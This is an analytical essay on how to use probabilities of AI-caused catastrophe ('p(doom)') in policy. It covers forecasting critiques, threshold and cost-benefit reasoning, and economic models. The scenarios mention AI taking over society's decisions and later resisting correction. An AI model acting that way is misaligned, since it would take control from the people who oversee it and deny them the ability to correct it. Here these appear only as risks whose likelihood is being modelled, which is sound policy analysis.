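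Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments using such forecasts, but not to academics or companies doing so. They write that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. People who benefit from these models would lose those benefits because of a speculative danger, so the government owes them an explanation of the probability.

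A forecaster could justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, by calculating it from a theory, or by showing a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of crashing from past cases in a *reference class*, such as all drivers in the same city. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%. The reference classes people have tried for human extinction from AI are the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

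Defenders of forecasting reply that no event has a perfect reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and quote Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but forecasters could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements.

Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on the choice of reference class. No new technology has ever wiped out humanity, so the risk looks close to zero if AI is classed with other new technologies. It looks high if AI is classed with the arrival of a more intelligent species, which was the starting point for the concerned group in the 2023 forecasting project. Past cases can't settle which class is right, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is over that choice.

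A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture.

Nothing similar exists for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming it has to match the human brain. Even if they are right, their estimate only helps predict when such AI will arrive, not whether people could control it. Splitting the danger into steps, as Joseph Carlsmith and Yoshua Bengio did, doesn't provide a theory either, because someone still has to guess the probability of each step. But it gives critics something specific to dispute, which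 is part of the explanation Narayanan and Kapoor want.

### Whether a record can expose inflated risks

That leaves the forecaster's record as a way to judge the number. But forecasts of extinction are hard to score, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that scoring rules barely penalise people who overestimate very small risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other never goes below 1%, so she says 1% even when the true probability is one in a million. The two would have to answer about a trillion questions for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect the second forecaster's habit.

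That conclusion is too strong. In the example, the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the tiny gap between their scores. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and a rough calculation suggests that about 80,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart, instead of a trillion. The forecasters differ only on events with a probability below 1%, which make up one in a hundred of these questions, so about 800 questions about such events would be enough.

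Few forecasters have answered enough questions about such rare events, so in practice a track record can't yet show whether 1% or one in a million is the better estimate of the probability of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes forecasts up. Someone torn between 0.01% and 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but 50 times the lower one. This complaint is weaker, because the average is also the right number to use in a decision.

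Another argument for stating numbers is that they make people accountable. Someone who writes "0.1%" can't later claim to have meant a different number, but someone who calls a risk "negligible" can claim to have meant anything from one in a million to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use "negligible" without saying how small a risk they mean.

Accountability works best for forecasts that people can check soon. Narayanan and Kapoor welcome forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects if the questions are clear. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined this by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought this definition too weak to matter for policy.

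Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in 2026 and kept their conclusion about extinction, adding the word "still" to the title.

### Why ignorance doesn't favour low risk

If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low. A reader made this point in a comment on the 2024 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and the reader asked how they could know that if forecasts are so unreliable.

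In a footnote to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they examined only the reasons why forecasts might be too high, not too low, because people who want to restrict freedom have to justify their estimates. This view about the burden of proof may justify a government in waiting for better evidence, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. The claim that restrictions would increase the risk also needs its own evidence, which they promised for a later essay.

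Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better security at AI companies might qualify, since it also protects against ordinary theft. The same reader agreed, but added that policies should also do good if the risk is high. Some useful policies will fail one of these tests. A costly measure that helps only if the danger is real is a bad choice if the probability is one in a million, but may be a good one if it is 10%. A government that rejects such a measure is acting as if the probability were below some level, even if no official states that level.

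### The threshold test

To make a decision, you rarely need an exact probability. You need to know whether it is above or below the level at which the best choice changes. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit, a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and the measure would remove a tenth of whatever risk there is. The measure breaks even at

cost / (loss × share of the risk removed) = 1 / (1,000 × 0.1) = 1%

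| Probability of catastrophe without the measure | Expected loss avoided | Worth 1 unit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | no |
| 1% | 1 | breaks even |
| 10% | 10 | yes |
| 20% | 20 | yes |

If a government would act on any risk above 1%, two experts who estimate the risk at 10% and 20% don't need to settle their dispute before it acts, because both figures are well above that. If they estimate 0.1% and 10%, whether the government should act depends on whose estimate is more accurate.

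The threshold depends on how else the government could spend the money. If it could spend the same unit on flood defences and avoid 15 units of loss, the AI measure has to avoid at least 15 too, which raises the threshold from 1% to 15%. Whether the probability is 10% or 20% then determines whether the measure is worth funding.

The threshold also depends on how much of the risk the measure removes, which people often know even less about than the probability. If the measure removes a hundredth of the risk, it breaks even when the probability is 10%. If it removes a thousandth, it breaks even only at 100%, so it could never be worth more than it costs. Officials may therefore learn more by asking a researcher how much a measure would reduce the risk than by asking for a p(doom).

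The probability has to assume that the measure isn't taken. Another reader of the 2024 essay explained this with asteroids. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid that threatened us, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be about zero, but we would still have to watch for them. The reader doubted that anyone could define a similar baseline for AI, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway, and concluded that probabilities were useless here.

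A speaker can say which preventive efforts an estimate assumes. In April 2023, Paul Christiano put the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build at 15%. He put it at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, with no deadline for that second figure. A government should start from something like the 15% when considering one extra measure, and from the 50% when judging the value of all safety work together.

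### Where economists put the threshold

Economists have tried to use dollars instead of invented units. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000).

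How much to spend then depends on what the spending achieves. In his main example, the danger comes after ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He counts only people already alive. The last two rows of the table apply his formula to higher risks than he used in these examples.

| Risk of extinction without spending | Best annual spending for ten years, share of GDP |
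|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 10% | about 40% |
| 20% | about 46% |

By the same formula, spending is worthwhile only if p(doom) is above about 0.24%. Doubling the risk from 10% to 20%, both far above that threshold, raises the best amount to spend by only about a sixth, because each additional dollar removes less risk and leaves people with less to live on.

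Jones compares these sums with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim this was the right amount.

The inputs for effectiveness are guesses, so Jones also ran ten million simulations with random values and a risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending was at least 1% of GDP a year in about 65% of them, but zero in a third, typically because the risk was low and spending was ineffective. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari saw "huge uncertainty" in the inputs but praised the attempt and warned against abandoning important problems for lack of data. Jones's simulations help with some of Narayanan and Kapoor's worries, because a reader can see which guesses change the result.

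An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), shows how a small difference in risk can change a decision when it falls on either side of a threshold. Jones asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. He supposed that AI raises growth to 10% a year, and that each year of using it carries either a 1% or a 2% risk of extinction. He called these two risks "completely made up".

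In one version of the model, each doubling of people's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being. If the extinction risk from using the AI is 1% a year, the best choice is to use it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2% a year, the best choice is to stop immediately. Stopping immediately becomes the best choice at about 1.7% a year, so the difference between 1% and 2% matters more here than the difference between 2% and 20%.

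The answer at a 1% annual risk also changes if extra consumption loses its value faster. Under a standard assumption about this, Jones found that people should use the AI for only four and a half years and accept a 4% total risk of extinction.

### Scenarios in place of a single estimate

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, took published estimates from PauseAI's list, which run from about 0% to nearly 100%, and declined to endorse any of them. They describe a catastrophe with four probabilities:

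- p₁, that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives;
- p₂, that such AI then takes over the main decisions in society;
- p₃, that its goals conflict with human well-being from the start;
- p₄, that its goals are good at first but it later goes wrong and resists correction.

The probability of catastrophe is then

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Growiec and Prettner made up values for the four inputs to match each published figure, and they warn against attributing those values to the speakers. Two of their scenarios show how much a single p(doom) leaves out. The last row follows from their formula.

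| | "Radically Agnostic" | "Grok Will Know Better" |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI arrives | 50% | 100% |
| It takes over | 50% | 80% |
| Its goals are bad from the start | 50% | 10% |
| It goes wrong later | 50% | 10% |
| **Catastrophe** | **19%** | **15%** |
| **AI takes over and serves people well** | **6%** | **65%** |

Someone who believes the first column and someone who believes the second would give similar answers in an interview. But the second person thinks AI will probably bring enormous benefits, so they would expect to lose much more if governments stopped it.

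Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would accept in exchange for 30% annual growth. The answer depends heavily on *risk aversion*, which in their model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With their preferred setting of 1.5, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance that AI kills everyone as soon as it takes over. The limit is 45% with a setting of 1 and about 0.001% with a setting of 2. Two people who agree on the probability could therefore disagree about whether to build the AI.

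The 0.28% is conditional on AI taking over, so it isn't directly comparable with an unconditional p(doom). Growiec and Prettner blur this distinction when they say that even Yann LeCun's estimate would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk. In their calculation, they assume that AI has already taken over, with a 1% chance that it has bad goals and a 1% chance that it goes wrong later. The combined risk is about 2%, or 200 times LeCun's ceiling of 0.01% (April 2024, for AI wiping out humanity, with no time period given).

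### When the loss has no limit

The threshold test works only if the loss is finite. If the loss in the first example is a million units instead of 1,000, the break-even probability falls from 1% to 0.001%, and even LeCun's ceiling is above it. If the loss is infinite, the break-even probability is zero, and any measure that might help is worth any sacrifice.

Some people treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would also prevent all future generations from being born. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning with *Pascal's wager*, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything you give up in this life by believing. They think this reasoning strongly influences the AI safety community, though many people there argue from high probabilities of extinction and don't need it.

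Treating extinction as an infinite loss makes its probability irrelevant. LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky would have to support the same measures, however much their estimates differ. Treating the loss as infinite also leads to contradictory advice. Banning advanced AI might prevent extinction by AI, but the banned AI might have prevented extinction by an engineered virus. Banning it and allowing it then both have infinite expected benefits, and subtracting one infinity from another gives no answer.

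The same problem appears in Growiec and Prettner's results when risk aversion is low (0.7). In some cases, the future with well-behaved AI has infinite value but the future without it doesn't, so the planner should build the AI even at a 99% risk of immediate extinction. When they give future years more weight, both futures have infinite value and the comparison is "not defined".

One option is to count only the people alive today, as Jones did. In his main example, large sums are justified even without counting future generations. Leaving them out is also a moral choice, and a controversial one, but he tested the effect of including one future generation the size of today's population. At a 1% risk, this raised the best level of spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. Readers who disagree with either choice can still see how it affects the answer.

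### Sound and unsound uses

| Use | Can an informal estimate support it? |
|---|---|
| Show that the speaker doesn't dismiss the risk | yes, if the figure is clearly above zero |
| Track one speaker's views over time | yes, if the event, horizon and condition stay the same |
| Find out where two people disagree | yes, if they also give figures for the steps |
| Test a decision against a threshold | yes, if every plausible figure is on the same side |
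| Rank speakers by how worried they are | no |
| Show a trend across different speakers | no |
| Supply an exact input for a cost-benefit calculation | no |

Even the first use can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They don't give the event or period the figure covers. They would reserve that label for figures about a thousand times lower. Because people read the same number so differently, they prefer plain statements such as the Center for AI Safety's call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They strongly disagree with that statement but admire its bluntness. A reporter can keep the number and make its meaning clearer by also quoting the speaker's own description of how serious the risk is.

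Tracking how a speaker's view changes requires answers to the same question at different times. The concerned group in the 2023 project answered the same question twice, so the fall in their median reflects a real change in their views. Geoffrey Hinton's figures for extinction are harder to compare, because the one he gave in late 2024 covered thirty years and the one he gave in September 2026 covered ten.

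Evan Hubinger may well be more worried than Dario Amodei, although a ranking by their numbers would put him lower. Hubinger gave "more than 10%" (September 2026) for AI killing all humans within a decade. That figure is a minimum, and it covers a much narrower event than Amodei's 25% (September 2025) for things going "really, really badly", with no deadline. The table of scenarios in Growiec and Prettner lists nine published estimates in one column without their horizons. They later describe such figures as covering the next 25 to 75 years, although Amodei, who is in the table, gave no period.

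Trends across speakers mislead in the same way. In April 2023, Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. A chart that started with his number and ended with Hubinger's would seem to show experts becoming less afraid, even if neither man had changed his mind.

For a cost-benefit calculation, an analyst can replace the single figure with several, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and report where the recommendation changes. If the recommendation is the same at all three, nobody needs to choose between them. If it changes between 0.1% and 1%, the analyst should give the evidence for each figure so that the public can see which judgment the policy depends on.
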